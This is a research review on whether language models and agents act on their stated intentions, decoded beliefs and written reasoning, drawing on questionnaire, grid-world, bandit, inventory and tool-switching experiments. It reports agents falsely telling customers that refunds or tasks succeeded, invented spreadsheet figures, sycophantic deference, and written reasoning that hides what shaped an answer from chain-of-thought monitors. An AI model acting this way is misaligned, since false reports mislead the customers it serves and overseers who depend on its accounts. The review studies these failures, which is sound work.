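The 0.40 that Kocielnik and colleagues describe as matching the human level is similar to the human figure but measures something different. The human figure shows whether people with stronger intentions act on them more than other people do, often weeks or months later. The model figure shows whether what one model says and does change together when its settings and questionnaire change, and the behaviour follows immediately. The link between stated intentions and behaviour across different models is a closer counterpart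 to the human figure. It was weak, between −0.03 and 0.24 for the four tasks, and eleven models are too few to measure it well.

Much of the correlation between stated intentions and behaviour also comes from the difference between the two questionnaires. For honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias, the observations form two clusters, one for each questionnaire, with little sign of a gradual relationship within either. Only in risk-taking did stronger endorsement go with better-fitting behaviour among runs that had the same questionnaire. Risk-taking had the weakest positive correlation, but it was the task where stated intentions came closest to predicting behaviour by degree, as a person's do.

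### Stable disposition or words in the context

What a model says about itself might match what it does for two plausible reasons. It may have acquired a stable disposition in training that affects both. A model that training has made cautious would describe itself as cautious and turn over few cards, even though neither caused the other. Alternatively, what the model says may influence what it does, because a questionnaire that is still in the context when the task begins can make some actions more likely.

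Separate sessions can tell these explanations apart because they change what the model receives before it acts:

same session: acts drawn from π(· | questionnaire, answers, task)
separate sessions: acts drawn from π(· | task)

When a model states its intentions in one session and acts in another, its answers can't affect its actions because they are not in its context. Any remaining link between the two must come from something the sessions share, such as the model's parameters or its general instruction. If the link disappears when the sessions are separated, the text in the context was probably producing it.

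For sycophancy, the link between stated intentions and behaviour disappeared. Models' answers to the questionnaire stayed fairly similar from one session to another, but their behaviour changed greatly. Models gave in to the conflicting opinion 0% of the time after a questionnaire about judging independently, 43% after one about deferring when uncertain, and 55% with no questionnaire in the context. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 went from hardly ever giving in to giving in on most dilemmas. An airline that interviewed its agent and then tested it in the same chat could form far too good an impression of it.

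The questions may have influenced the models' behaviour more than the models' own answers did. Switching from one sycophancy questionnaire to the other shifted behaviour by 7.5 standard deviations, but stated attitudes by only 0.9. If the models had been acting on their stated attitudes, such a small shift in attitudes should not have changed their behaviour so much. It seems more likely that they took the approach in the questionnaire as a hint about what to do. A researcher could test this by keeping the questions and replacing the model's answers with ones it didn't give.

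Even a questionnaire that never mentioned the task changed the models' behaviour. After answering the Big Five personality questionnaire, models gave in 17% of the time instead of 55%, and turned over 13.2 cards instead of 8.9. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that questions about traits or values bring related ideas into the context, which then affect what the model writes. This is plausible, but all the questionnaires were about the model itself. A questionnaire about an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would show whether any long block of questions has the same effect.

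People also react to being asked, which psychologists call the *question-behaviour effect*. Conner and Norman cite studies in which just asking people how much they would regret not going for cervical screening, or not using a sports centre, strengthened the link between their intentions and what they did.

Honesty is the best candidate for a stable disposition, since most of its correlation between stated intentions and behaviour remained when the two were measured in separate sessions. This was mostly due to Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B, which had separate-session correlations of 0.86 or more for honesty. Seven of the other eight models were at 0.15 or below. Across all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation in separate sessions. Qwen3 235B fell from 0.72 within a session, one of the strongest correlations, to −0.14.

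The implicit-bias result suggests that models with stronger intentions to be fair give more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people who try hard to suppress a bias and end up showing it more. They suspect that safety training has changed what models say about bias more than it has changed their underlying associations.

The second part of this is easier to accept than the comparison with people, because the scoring alone could produce a negative correlation. Suppose a model always gives stereotyped answers but endorses avoiding bias more strongly than it endorses the fast, intuitive approach. Its behaviour will fit the intuitive approach better, so high endorsement will go with a poor fit even though its intentions have not made its behaviour any worse. The models' behaviour on this task was almost the same in both kinds of session (a correlation of 0.98). When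 the researchers compared matched runs using the raw bias score, only a weak correlation of 0.16 remained. The models' stated value still clearly did not match their behaviour, since those that said they intended to avoid bias mostly went on giving stereotyped answers.

### Giving the model a character

Changing the temperature gives a model little identity, so it might act more consistently with a character to play. To test this, the researchers replaced the 27 settings with 30 short character descriptions, including a former Olympic discus thrower, a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians and a youth pastor who enjoys video games.

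The characters made the models' self-reports more stable. The correlation between stated intentions in the two kinds of session rose from 0.53 to 0.67, and for openness it rose from 0.01 to 0.61. Without characters, then, a model's openness score had varied more or less at random around its average, so it was unlikely to predict anything. With characters, the score was stable enough that it could reasonably have predicted behaviour, at least within a session, but its correlation was only 0.21 with risk-taking and close to zero with honesty and implicit bias.

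The models' behaviour did not come to match their stated intentions. No model that had lost the link between intentions and behaviour across sessions regained it. The correlation for sycophancy rose only from −0.07 to 0.09, and the correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38, mainly because it dropped in the three models where it had been strong.

This is a weak test of the roles that companies actually give their agents, because there is no obvious reason why a discus thrower should turn over fewer cards than a bus driver. A role that describes the behaviour in question could have more effect, and the personas that Okada and colleagues wrote for their foraging game did make agents more cautious or bolder. The 30 characters show that a model can describe itself in the same distinctive way every time without acting distinctively. A stable intention is a good sign that a person will follow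 through, but getting the same answer twice from one of these models is a much weaker sign that it will.

A model's questionnaire answers can also be consistent with each other without predicting its behaviour. In people, attitude and intention have a correlation of about 0.49. In the models, the correlation was at least 0.70 in three of the four versions of the experiment for which the researchers tabulate it, so the models' answers fitted the theory of planned behaviour better than people's do. Their training data presumably included a lot of text about how attitudes and intentions go together, which would help them answer consistently whatever they did afterwards.

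### From questionnaires to agents

The models in these experiments, all from 2025 or earlier, answered short prompts and had no tools or long tasks to complete. Kocielnik and colleagues warn that agents doing extended work may behave differently.

The steering effect could well matter in agents, because an agent's context includes its own plans and notes. A statement such as "I will check the fare rules before cancelling" may make the check more likely as long as it stays in the context. A written plan would then be useful even if it were no guide to the agent's lasting dispositions. However, an agent can still fail to act on its own reasoning at the next step.

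Self-reports from agents doing real tasks can also be unreliable. In the airline tests by Rabanser and colleagues, for example, most agents' confidence ratings were unreliable. These ratings were about finished work, which should be easier to report on than future behaviour because the agent can still see the record of its work.

Testing whether an agent acts on a value it states requires a task that makes the value hard to follow, because an easy task gives the agent little reason to abandon it. In one session, the airline could ask its agent whether it follows the refund rules. In another, a simulated customer could demand a refund that the rules forbid and refuse to end the conversation until the agent gave in.

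## Whether agents act on what they know and reason

What an agent says before a task may not match what it does, because the context has changed by the time it acts. An agent can also recognise a problem during a task, write it down, and then fail to take it into account. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had agents manage an importer's stock through a simulated half-year. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5, correctly noted in week 16 that the port was congested. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, but it ordered nothing because it was counting 104 units in transit that were held up by the congestion it had identified.

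A supervisor who sees only the final bill can't tell whether an agent misread the situation or failed to act on what it knew. Better information would help only if the agent misread the situation.

### Two ways to lose value

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure these losses separately. Suppose an agent delivering a parcel believes the customer is at home (state 1) with probability 0.7 and at her office (state 2) with probability 0.3. The agent values the outcomes as follows.

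| Action | Value if she is at home | Value if she is at the office | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: deliver to her home | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| b: deliver to her office | 0 | 2 | 0.6 |

Given these beliefs, the agent should go to her home. If it goes to the office instead, it gives up 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 of expected value. This loss is the *belief-action gap*, R. If v(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, and E is the average over the agent's own beliefs about the state,

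R = max_a′ E[v(s, a′)] − E[v(s, a)]

An agent that knew where the customer was would always pick the right address, and could expect 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3. Without knowing, the best it can expect is 0.7. The difference of 0.6 is the *value of perfect information*, I:

I = E[max_a′ v(s, a′)] − max_a′ E[v(s, a′)]

The agent's total regret is R + I, or 0.7. Going to the home address would only reduce it to 0.6, while phoning the customer first could bring it to zero.

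R measures an agent against its own beliefs and preferences, so an agent that is badly wrong about the world can still have an R of zero.

### Beliefs and actions in a grid world

Okcu and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, in a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text. The agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It made 3,194 decisions across 200 runs. For each decision, the researchers recorded which action it chose after reasoning and which it chose when forced to answer at once.

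Nobody can observe a model's beliefs or preferences directly, so the researchers estimated both. For beliefs, they trained *probes*, small classifiers that use the network's internal activity to predict the agent's position and whether it has the key. For preferences, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the values that would best explain an agent's choices.

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
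|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total regret, R + I | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Spread of the decoded beliefs (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the agent's actions more consistent with its decoded beliefs, even though those beliefs became less precise. When the probes were tested on states outside their training data, they identified the agent's exact position 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterwards.

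The fall in R probably overstates the improvement, because less certain beliefs can lower R by themselves. Suppose the delivery agent lowers its probability that the customer is at home to two thirds. Both addresses then have an expected value of 0.67, so going to the office has an R of zero, although the agent acts exactly as before. The loss moves into I, which rises to 0.67. Total regret is less sensitive to this. In the experiment it fell by 15%, and by only 4% in states new to the probes. The researchers also fitted separate values before and after reasoning, so the two columns may not be on quite the same scale.

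It is also unclear whether the agent's beliefs really became vaguer. The whole grid was in the prompt, so the agent had no reason to be unsure where it was. This information may just have been harder for a probe to read by the end of the reasoning, when the model was about to write its action.

Asking the model is more direct. In three decisions the agent tried to walk into a wall, but when the researchers separately asked about that direction, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Three cases show that this can happen, but not how often. The question may also have led the model to check something it had ignored while acting.

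All this comes from one small model in a toy world, with values inferred from its behaviour.

### The knowing-doing gap

An earlier name for the problem is the *knowing-doing gap*. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured it in a game with several buttons, each paying random rewards around a different average. A good player has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better. A standard method called UCB gives each button i a score, which in its common form is

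score_i = average reward_i + √(2 ln t / n_i)

where t is the number of presses so far and n_i is how often the player has pressed that button. After 21 presses, a button that has averaged 0.5 over 20 presses scores 1.05, while one that paid 0.3 on its only press scores 2.77. The method chooses the second button because so little is known about it. Untried buttons come before all others.

The researchers told Gemma2 27B, a mid-sized Google model, to calculate the scores and act on them. Its reasoning identified the right button 87% of the time, but the model typically worked out that it should try something new and then pressed a familiar button. Even when its reasoning was correct, it chose the best button it had already tried 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction) and the right one only 21% of the time.

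As a remedy, Schmied and colleagues trained smaller Gemma2 models by reinforcement learning, rewarding the reasoning that led to good results in the game. The share of buttons the smallest model tried then rose by about 12 percentage points. An extra reward for untried buttons raised that share from 50% to 70%. The simplest fix, making the agent try every button once at the start, worked best. With that information, the 27B model came close to UCB's results. The researchers conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but the 87% and 21% figures come from the 27B model, which they didn't train.

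Smaller models often reason incorrectly, so they have no correct conclusion to act on. *PaperGuide* (2026) used a similar test with three buttons on two models with 7 billion parameters. Their reasoning was right in only 13.7% and 16.5% of steps. When it was right, they acted on it 41.6% and 50.3% of the time, respectively.

A similar gap appears when models decide whether to use a tool, such as a calculator. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), models called a tool they didn't need, or failed to call one they did, in 26.5 to 54.0% of arithmetic tasks. Probes suggested that most of these errors arose after the model had internally encoded whether it needed the tool.

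Training models to reason seems to help them act on what they know. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared how often models correctly judged that they needed a tool but didn't use it with how often they misjudged the need but still acted correctly. The difference was 42.58 percentage points for an ordinary version of Qwen3 235B and 1.96 for the reasoning version. The smaller difference doesn't show that the reasoning version had stopped making these errors, because both could have been equally common.

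*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) found that models would have earned more in about 95% of strategic games if they had responded optimally to the beliefs that probes decoded from them. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't reason in writing. When the researchers put the decoded beliefs into the prompt, the models' choices changed a lot but their payoffs didn't consistently improve. Sobotka and colleagues also use the term "belief-action gap", but they measure the loss in the game's points, whereas Okcu and colleagues measure it by the model's inferred preferences.

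### Diagnosing a problem and handling it

The stock-management test used newer models and let them explain themselves. Each week the agent saw noisy signs of six hidden conditions, such as port congestion or a failing supplier, and had to write down what it thought was happening before it placed an order. A grader model checked which problems the agent named. Deb and Krishnan then compared the agent's costs with those of a simple ordering rule that ignored all the signs, and of a reference program that saw the same signs as the agent and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

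skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference)

A skill of 0 means that the agent did no better than the simple rule, and 1 means that it matched the reference.

| Model | Problems it named | Average delay in naming them | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 |
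| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 |

All four models recognised most problems almost at once, but two of them would have done better on average by ignoring the signs and following the simple rule. GPT-5.4 often did too little, never ordering an inspection in 63% of the simulations with quality problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro could do far too much. When a canal closed for two weeks, it paid for air freight and ordered 80 more units, although 117 were already on their way and weekly demand was about 20.

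Deb and Krishnan attribute the differences to how the models acted rather than what they knew. That fits the table, but an agent counts as knowing about a problem here if it names it. The right order also depends on how long the problem will last, and an agent can know that the port is congested without knowing that. The reference program was given the true probabilities of each problem starting and ending, while the agents had only a description in words. The detection rate doesn't penalise false alarms, so an agent that named every problem every week would score 100%. Each model also played each of the 50 simulations only once.

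The agents ran out of stock more often in the bad weeks they had diagnosed than in those they had missed. The worst weeks are probably the easiest to recognise, so this doesn't mean that the diagnosis hurt the agents.

### Claims of success

An agent can also misreport what it has just done. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 runs by eight models on τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service test that Rabanser and colleagues used. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of those (36%) they claimed success in their closing message, for example by telling the customer that a refund was on its way when the database had no record of it.

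Agents made these false claims in about 6% of all runs. But a customer who is told that everything has gone through needs to know what share of such claims are false. In the airline tasks, the agents succeeded in 1,404 runs and falsely claimed success in about 177 failed ones. If they also claimed success in every successful run, about one claim in nine was false.

GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but in the failures Advani inspected, it used this reasoning to argue that the action should have worked and did not check whether it had.

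False claims also varied by setting, making up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could operate the phone and see whether the fix had worked. An independent check may discourage false claims, but only telecom had one, and it differed from the other settings in many ways.

Advani identified false claims by looking for wording such as "successfully" in the closing messages of failed runs. This method could count some true statements as false. For example, an agent that issued a refund against the rules and accurately reported it would have failed the task, and might be counted as having made a false claim. In a second test, AppWorld, the agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database, so Advani did not have to rely on their wording. The agents recorded "success" in 76% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record. However, those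 agents ran on much older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

Other language models, used as judges, were poor at spotting agents' false claims of success in τ²-bench. Given a false success and a real one, the best judge rated the false one as more suspicious 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A simple classifier based on the agents' vocabulary did so about 83% of the time. The judges seem to have taken confident wording as evidence of success, and they tended to rate an agent that admitted failure as less successful than one that wrongly claimed success.

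A model may tell a customer "Your refund has been processed" without checking, because customer-service conversations often end that way. If the claim is false, the effect on the customer is the same whether or not the model lied deliberately. The same was true when an agent filled a spreadsheet with invented figures.

### How people explain their choices

People can be wrong about their own behaviour too, particularly about its causes. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. No one gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by relying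 on a plausible theory of why someone would make them, rather than by observing what went on in their own minds.

People can even explain choices they didn't make. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. When they didn't notice, they gave reasons, some of which mentioned features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

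A shopping agent that chooses a product because of the order in which it saw the options, then praises the product's quality, resembles the shoppers who chose stockings. But the experiments on people concern the reasons they give for their choices, whereas Advani's agents misreported what had happened. No one gave people the same customer-service tasks, so we don't know how often human clerks would mistakenly claim success.

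### What written reasoning shows

The shoppers explained their choices afterwards, but an agent usually writes its reasoning (often called its *chain of thought*) before it acts, so the reasoning can affect the action.

Okcu and colleagues tested this by giving the model the prompt from one decision followed by part of its reasoning from another, then forcing it to choose. On average, it gave a probability of 60 to 67% to the action that belonged to the borrowed reasoning, and only 13 to 17% to the action it had originally chosen for that prompt. Like the people who defended the wrong photograph, the model continued from reasons that weren't its own. Adding one sentence in favour of its second choice was also often enough to change the model's choice. This worked every time when the model gave the action it would otherwise have taken a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that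 probability was 95% or above. A neutral sentence changed the choice in about 10% of cases.

But a model can settle on an action before its written reasoning announces the choice. In 95 of the runs, the researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose an action. Its preferred action changed six times on average, then settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the text explicitly announced the choice, the preference had settled a median of 523 tokens earlier, so several paragraphs of apparent deliberation came after it.

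However, the point at which the model settles on an action can be identified only in hindsight. Even when it gave its eventual action a probability above 90%, its preference still had a 9% chance of changing again. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that reasoning steps after a model has settled do not seem to affect its answer. That may be true of the steps a model normally writes, but the inserted sentences show that different text can still change its choice when it is nearly certain.

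How much of a model's written reasoning is for show depends on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that on easy recall questions, they could detect a model's final answer with probes of its internal activations long before a monitor could tell it from the text. Stopping the model early saved up to 80% of its tokens with similar accuracy. On hard science questions it saved only 30%, because the model was still working out the answer. The reasoning changed direction almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large shift in belief, so these changes probably reflected real uncertainty.

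A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. In a 2025 Anthropic study, researchers slipped hints into questions, and when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to answer, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time. OpenAI researchers reported more encouraging results later that year. Monitors with access to a model's reasoning generally detected misbehaviour better than monitors with access to only its actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor.

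These findings are compatible. An agent may have to write out a complicated plan in order to follow it, but it can act on a simple cue without mentioning it. If an airline agent's reasoning includes a plan to cancel a booking before checking the fare rules, a supervisor has good reason to step in. Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

How much written reasoning reveals may also vary from one model to the next. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a chain of conditions that must all hold, and proposes that developers disclose an indicator for each. If several indicators show a problem, the earliest one in the chain marks where monitoring first failed. Developers could choose their own tests, which would let them adopt better methods as these appear but could make it harder to compare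 models from different companies.

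## How earlier routines persist within a session

An agent's context records its earlier actions and reasoning, and both can affect what it does next. Suppose an airline's agent has issued two hundred refunds with one tool, and the airline then moves refunds to another tool without announcing it. The agent might see its calls fail and look for an alternative, or it might keep calling the old tool.

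HABD discusses this as behavioural inertia. It claims that people repeat themselves to save effort, while agents refine their behaviour through an explicit objective, "maintaining rigorous pattern consistency" (Zhang and colleagues). The two claims about agents fit together awkwardly, because an agent that keeps improving has to drop patterns that stop working.

### Habit and mental set in people

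*Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?* (McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) describes habits as learned associations between a cue and a behaviour, which starts automatically when a person meets the cue. A strict test of a habit is whether the behaviour continues after its result has lost its value. In a 2011 study, David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave people at a cinema either fresh or week-old popcorn. Those who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh, even though they didn't like it. In a meeting room, without the usual cues, people with the same habit ate less of the stale popcorn.

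Habit may start most of what people do in a day. NDTV reports that in *How habitual is everyday life?* by Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), 105 people logged their activities six times a day for a week, and 65% of these activities began automatically. According to the University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by "autopilot", not choice, finds new study* (2025), 46% were both habitual and matched the person's intentions. That leaves roughly a fifth that habit started without a matching intention. These figures rely on people's own reports of what they did automatically, and a diary can't show whether they would have carried on if the activity had become pointless.

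People can also get stuck in a way of thinking after a few minutes of practice. In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people measured out water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, for example, they had to measure out 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, pour off 21, and then pour off 3 twice:

127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

After several problems with the same solution, Luchins gave people jars holding 23, 49 and 3 units and asked them to measure out 20 units of water. The familiar method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3. Most people who had practised the long method kept using it, while people who started with the later problems nearly always found the short one. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, only the short method works (28 − 3), and many of the practised group failed to find it. Psychologists call this a *mental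 set*, or the Einstellung effect. Luchins had some participants write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the later problems, which helped some but not all.

The old method usually still works in the water-jar problems, but it stops working in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which David Grant and Esta Berg described in 1948. People sort cards that differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols, and the experimenter tells them only whether each choice is right. Once someone has sorted enough cards correctly by colour, the rule changes without warning, for example to shape. Continuing to sort by colour is a *perseverative error*. Healthy adults usually make a few of these errors and then switch, while people with damage to the frontal lobes often make many more.

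### How past actions affect the next one

A person's habit is stored in the brain, but a routine that an agent picks up during a session depends on the record of its earlier actions in the context, because the model doesn't change.

Earlier actions can make similar ones more probable because the model learned from text that tends to continue as it began. If ten entries in a log use the same command, the eleventh probably will too. Suppose two tools start out equally likely, and each past use of a tool adds 0.3 to its score z. At temperature 1, after ten uses of the first tool, its probability is

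1 / (1 + exp(−10 × 0.3)) = 95%

A failure message in the context lowers the old tool's score. If each failure subtracts 0.5, but the failed call still adds 0.3 as another use, the old tool has to fail 15 times before the two tools' scores are equal again. If each failure subtracts 5, the agent chooses the other tool 85% of the time after a single failure. Real models don't follow a formula this simple, but whether an agent adapts depends on how strongly it responds to failures compared with its own past actions.

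In a new session without this record, the agent is again equally likely to choose either tool. So restarting an agent can remove a routine, much as moving to a meeting room weakened the popcorn habit. The routine can survive a restart if the harness has saved it in notes for later sessions. Restarting can't remove a preference that comes from training, such as a tendency to pick the first product on a page.

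### When the working tool changes

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts the card-sorting test for agents. On each turn, a simulated user asks the agent to arrange a meeting, for example 75 minutes for Hiroshi and Lena on Tuesday morning. The agent has three groups of five tools, all of which do the same job of finding a free time. The tools have neutral names, such as "calendar_lookup" and "slot_window_lookup". Only one group works at any time, and tools in the other groups return a bare failure message.

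Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then resumed each saved session in three versions. Group A started working again in the first, group C worked for the first time in the second, and group B kept working in the third, which was the control. After turn 65, Ye branched the first two versions in the same way, and the sessions ended at turn 90. Because the versions share everything up to the change, a difference between them reflects the change and not the agent's earlier choices. Each model went through this 16 times.

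*Set-shifting accuracy* is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change:

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

An agent that makes 80% of its calls to the working group after one change and 50% after the next scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The measure penalises any call to another group, even if the agent completes the task. An agent that calls the working group and one other group on every turn scores 0.5 for each period, or 0.125 over three periods, even if it completes every task.

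The table covers turns 41 to 65. The first column of figures comes from the control, and the others from the version in which group C began to work.

| Model | Calls to the working group, no change | Calls to the working group, change to C | Turns with no call to C | Turns with calls to all three groups | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 40% | 34% | 20% | 66% |
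| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 70% | 23% | 57% | 15% | 39% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 40% | 17% | 39% | 46% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 25% | 13% | 51% | 87% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite showed the clearest persistence. By turn 40, DeepSeek had settled on B in 12 of its 16 runs, making at least 80% of its calls to B. When it later failed to call C in these runs, it always went back to B. Gemini had settled on B in 10 runs and went back to it 93% of the time. These are perseverative errors like those in the card-sorting test.

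Some DeepSeek runs settled into a routine even earlier. In one, the agent chose A at the start and kept using it after the changes to B and then C. On each turn it called two tools from group A, and both failed. It noted "All failed", took some possible times from a time-zone tool, and drafted the invitation anyway. Over the 25 turns after the second change, only the date and the participants' names varied.

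MiMo-V2.5, by contrast, had settled on B in only two of its 16 runs, so in most runs it had no routine to abandon. When A started working again, 82% of MiMo's calls went to the working group, twice the share in the control, because it had never stopped calling A. Without the control, this would have looked like excellent adaptation. When C started working, one MiMo run went from three calls per turn to eight but called only A and B.

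In a smaller test, with only four or five runs per model, Ye replaced the bare failure messages with one saying that the tool was temporarily unavailable. The accuracy of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek hardly changed, which suggests that the bare messages don't explain why the agents didn't switch. The main patterns also appeared in a second harness, with four runs per model.

No people took the test, so it can't show whether agents persist more than people do. People might also stick with familiar software for a while after it starts failing, though few would probably keep using it for 25 meetings in a row.

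### Calling several tools at once

GPT-5.5 usually called the working group along with others, and it kept to the same combination of groups throughout only 9% of the periods between changes. Its set-shifting accuracy was therefore low, but it completed more tasks than the other three models after the change to C. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved similarly in six additional runs and completed 99% of tasks after that change. When A started working again, Opus made 97% of its calls to A, compared with 46% for GPT-5.5.

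Calling several tools protects the user if one of them fails without warning. If the tools only look things up, the extra calls take some time and money. Calling several tools would be a bad habit in an agent that issues refunds, since two working tools could pay the customer twice. Ye's test did not measure this risk, because only one group of tools worked at a time and these tools only searched a calendar.

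The number of tool groups an agent called per turn also depended on how the tools were described. In another set of tasks, on cloud storage, Ye presented five groups of tools either as parts of one service or as competing providers. GPT-5.5 called all five groups per turn in the first case and an average of 1.15 in the second. Across the models and tasks, agents called fewer groups per turn when the tools were described as competing providers in 53 of 64 matched pairs of runs.

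Ye also tried telling the agents to adapt by sticking with whichever tool had just worked, switching to another group as soon as it failed, and not mixing groups in one turn.

| Model | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5's improvement mattered less to the user than its accuracy gain suggests, because it was already completing most tasks and had lost most of its accuracy by mixing groups, which the instruction forbids. Some of the gain was real, since the share of turns on which it failed to call a newly working group C fell from 18% to zero. DeepSeek's share fell from 36% to zero, which matters more because DeepSeek had been failing those tasks.

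The instruction hardly helped the two models that ranked lower on a general capability index. MiMo's share of turns without a call to C even rose, from 34% to 44%. Four models are too few to establish that stronger models follow such instructions better, but the results show that a supervisor can't rely on an instruction to break a routine in every model.

The instruction amounts to win-stay, lose-shift, which was a poor rule in the gambling experiments because a good option often lost by chance. In Ye's test, a failure always means the group isn't working, so the rule is close to ideal. An agent whose tools sometimes fail at random would need to tolerate more failures before switching, or it would abandon a good tool after one timeout.

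### Judging its own search

Agents can also stick with a course of action because they judge its results too favorably. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, call this *inertia bias* and built the IBIS benchmark to measure it. Each case consists of a factual question, a search query and the results Google returned. Three people judged what to do next, and the researchers kept only the cases where all three agreed. In 245 cases, the results were clearly irrelevant and the right step was to search again. In another 209, at least one page was worth opening.

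The models received each case in two forms with the same question and results. In one, the conversation showed the model making the search itself, while in the other the results appeared as outside information. In a third arrangement, the model judged whether the results were relevant, using a separate context that contained only the task, the query and the results. The table gives the error rates on the 245 cases with irrelevant results.

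| Model | Own query | Outside information | Separate context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.9% | 12.7% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.2% | 18.4% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 37.6% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.6% | 40.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.9% | 74.7% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 73.9% | 58.8% | 49.4% |

Every model's error rate was 14 to 39 percentage points higher when the query appeared to be its own. In 92% of the cases where a model was right in one form and wrong in the other, it was wrong when the query appeared to be its own. The 18 features of the search results that the researchers checked, such as number and length, didn't predict which cases would change.

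But Qwen3-Max had written the queries when the researchers built the benchmark, so the other five models were judging searches that the conversation attributed to them but that they hadn't made. A person who knew that someone else had made a search would have little reason to defend it. A record of the search in the context was still enough to influence these models' judgments, just as borrowed reasoning changed the choices of the model that Okcu and colleagues tested.

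It is less certain that models are attached to their queries. On the 209 cases with a page worth opening, all six models did better with their "own" query (error rates of 0 to 5%) than with outside information (3 to 14%). A model that has just searched may be more likely to open a page, whether or not the results are good, because opening a page is what usually follows a search. A test could separate these explanations by keeping the format of the conversation but attributing the search to another agent. If the errors stayed as high, the usual sequence of steps would be the better explanation.

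The separate context reduced errors on irrelevant results for all six models, most of all for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the effect of starting a new session. But the separate context also gives the model a more specific question, so removing the agent's history may not account for the whole improvement. A model working in a separate context can also wrongly reject a page whose title and summary look irrelevant, such as an annual report with the required figure deep inside.

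In a complete research agent, the effect on final answers was smaller because the agent could recover from a bad search. With GPT-4o, removing the separate check of search results lowered accuracy on GAIA from 61.8% to 59.4%, or four questions out of 165. Training can also reduce the bias. After the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on decisions like these, it still made errors in about a third of cases, but its error rates were nearly the same for its own query (33.1%) and for outside information (31.4%).

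### Opinions that stay the same

An agent's stated opinions may also change little as evidence accumulates. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026), GPT-4.1 played simulated slot machines for up to 50 rounds in the role of a rich, middle-income or poor person. After each round, it rated the risk from 0 to 100. When it played a poor person, its ratings settled at about 65 within a few rounds and had a correlation of only 0.03 with the round number. Dubedy concludes that the model hardly updated its beliefs.

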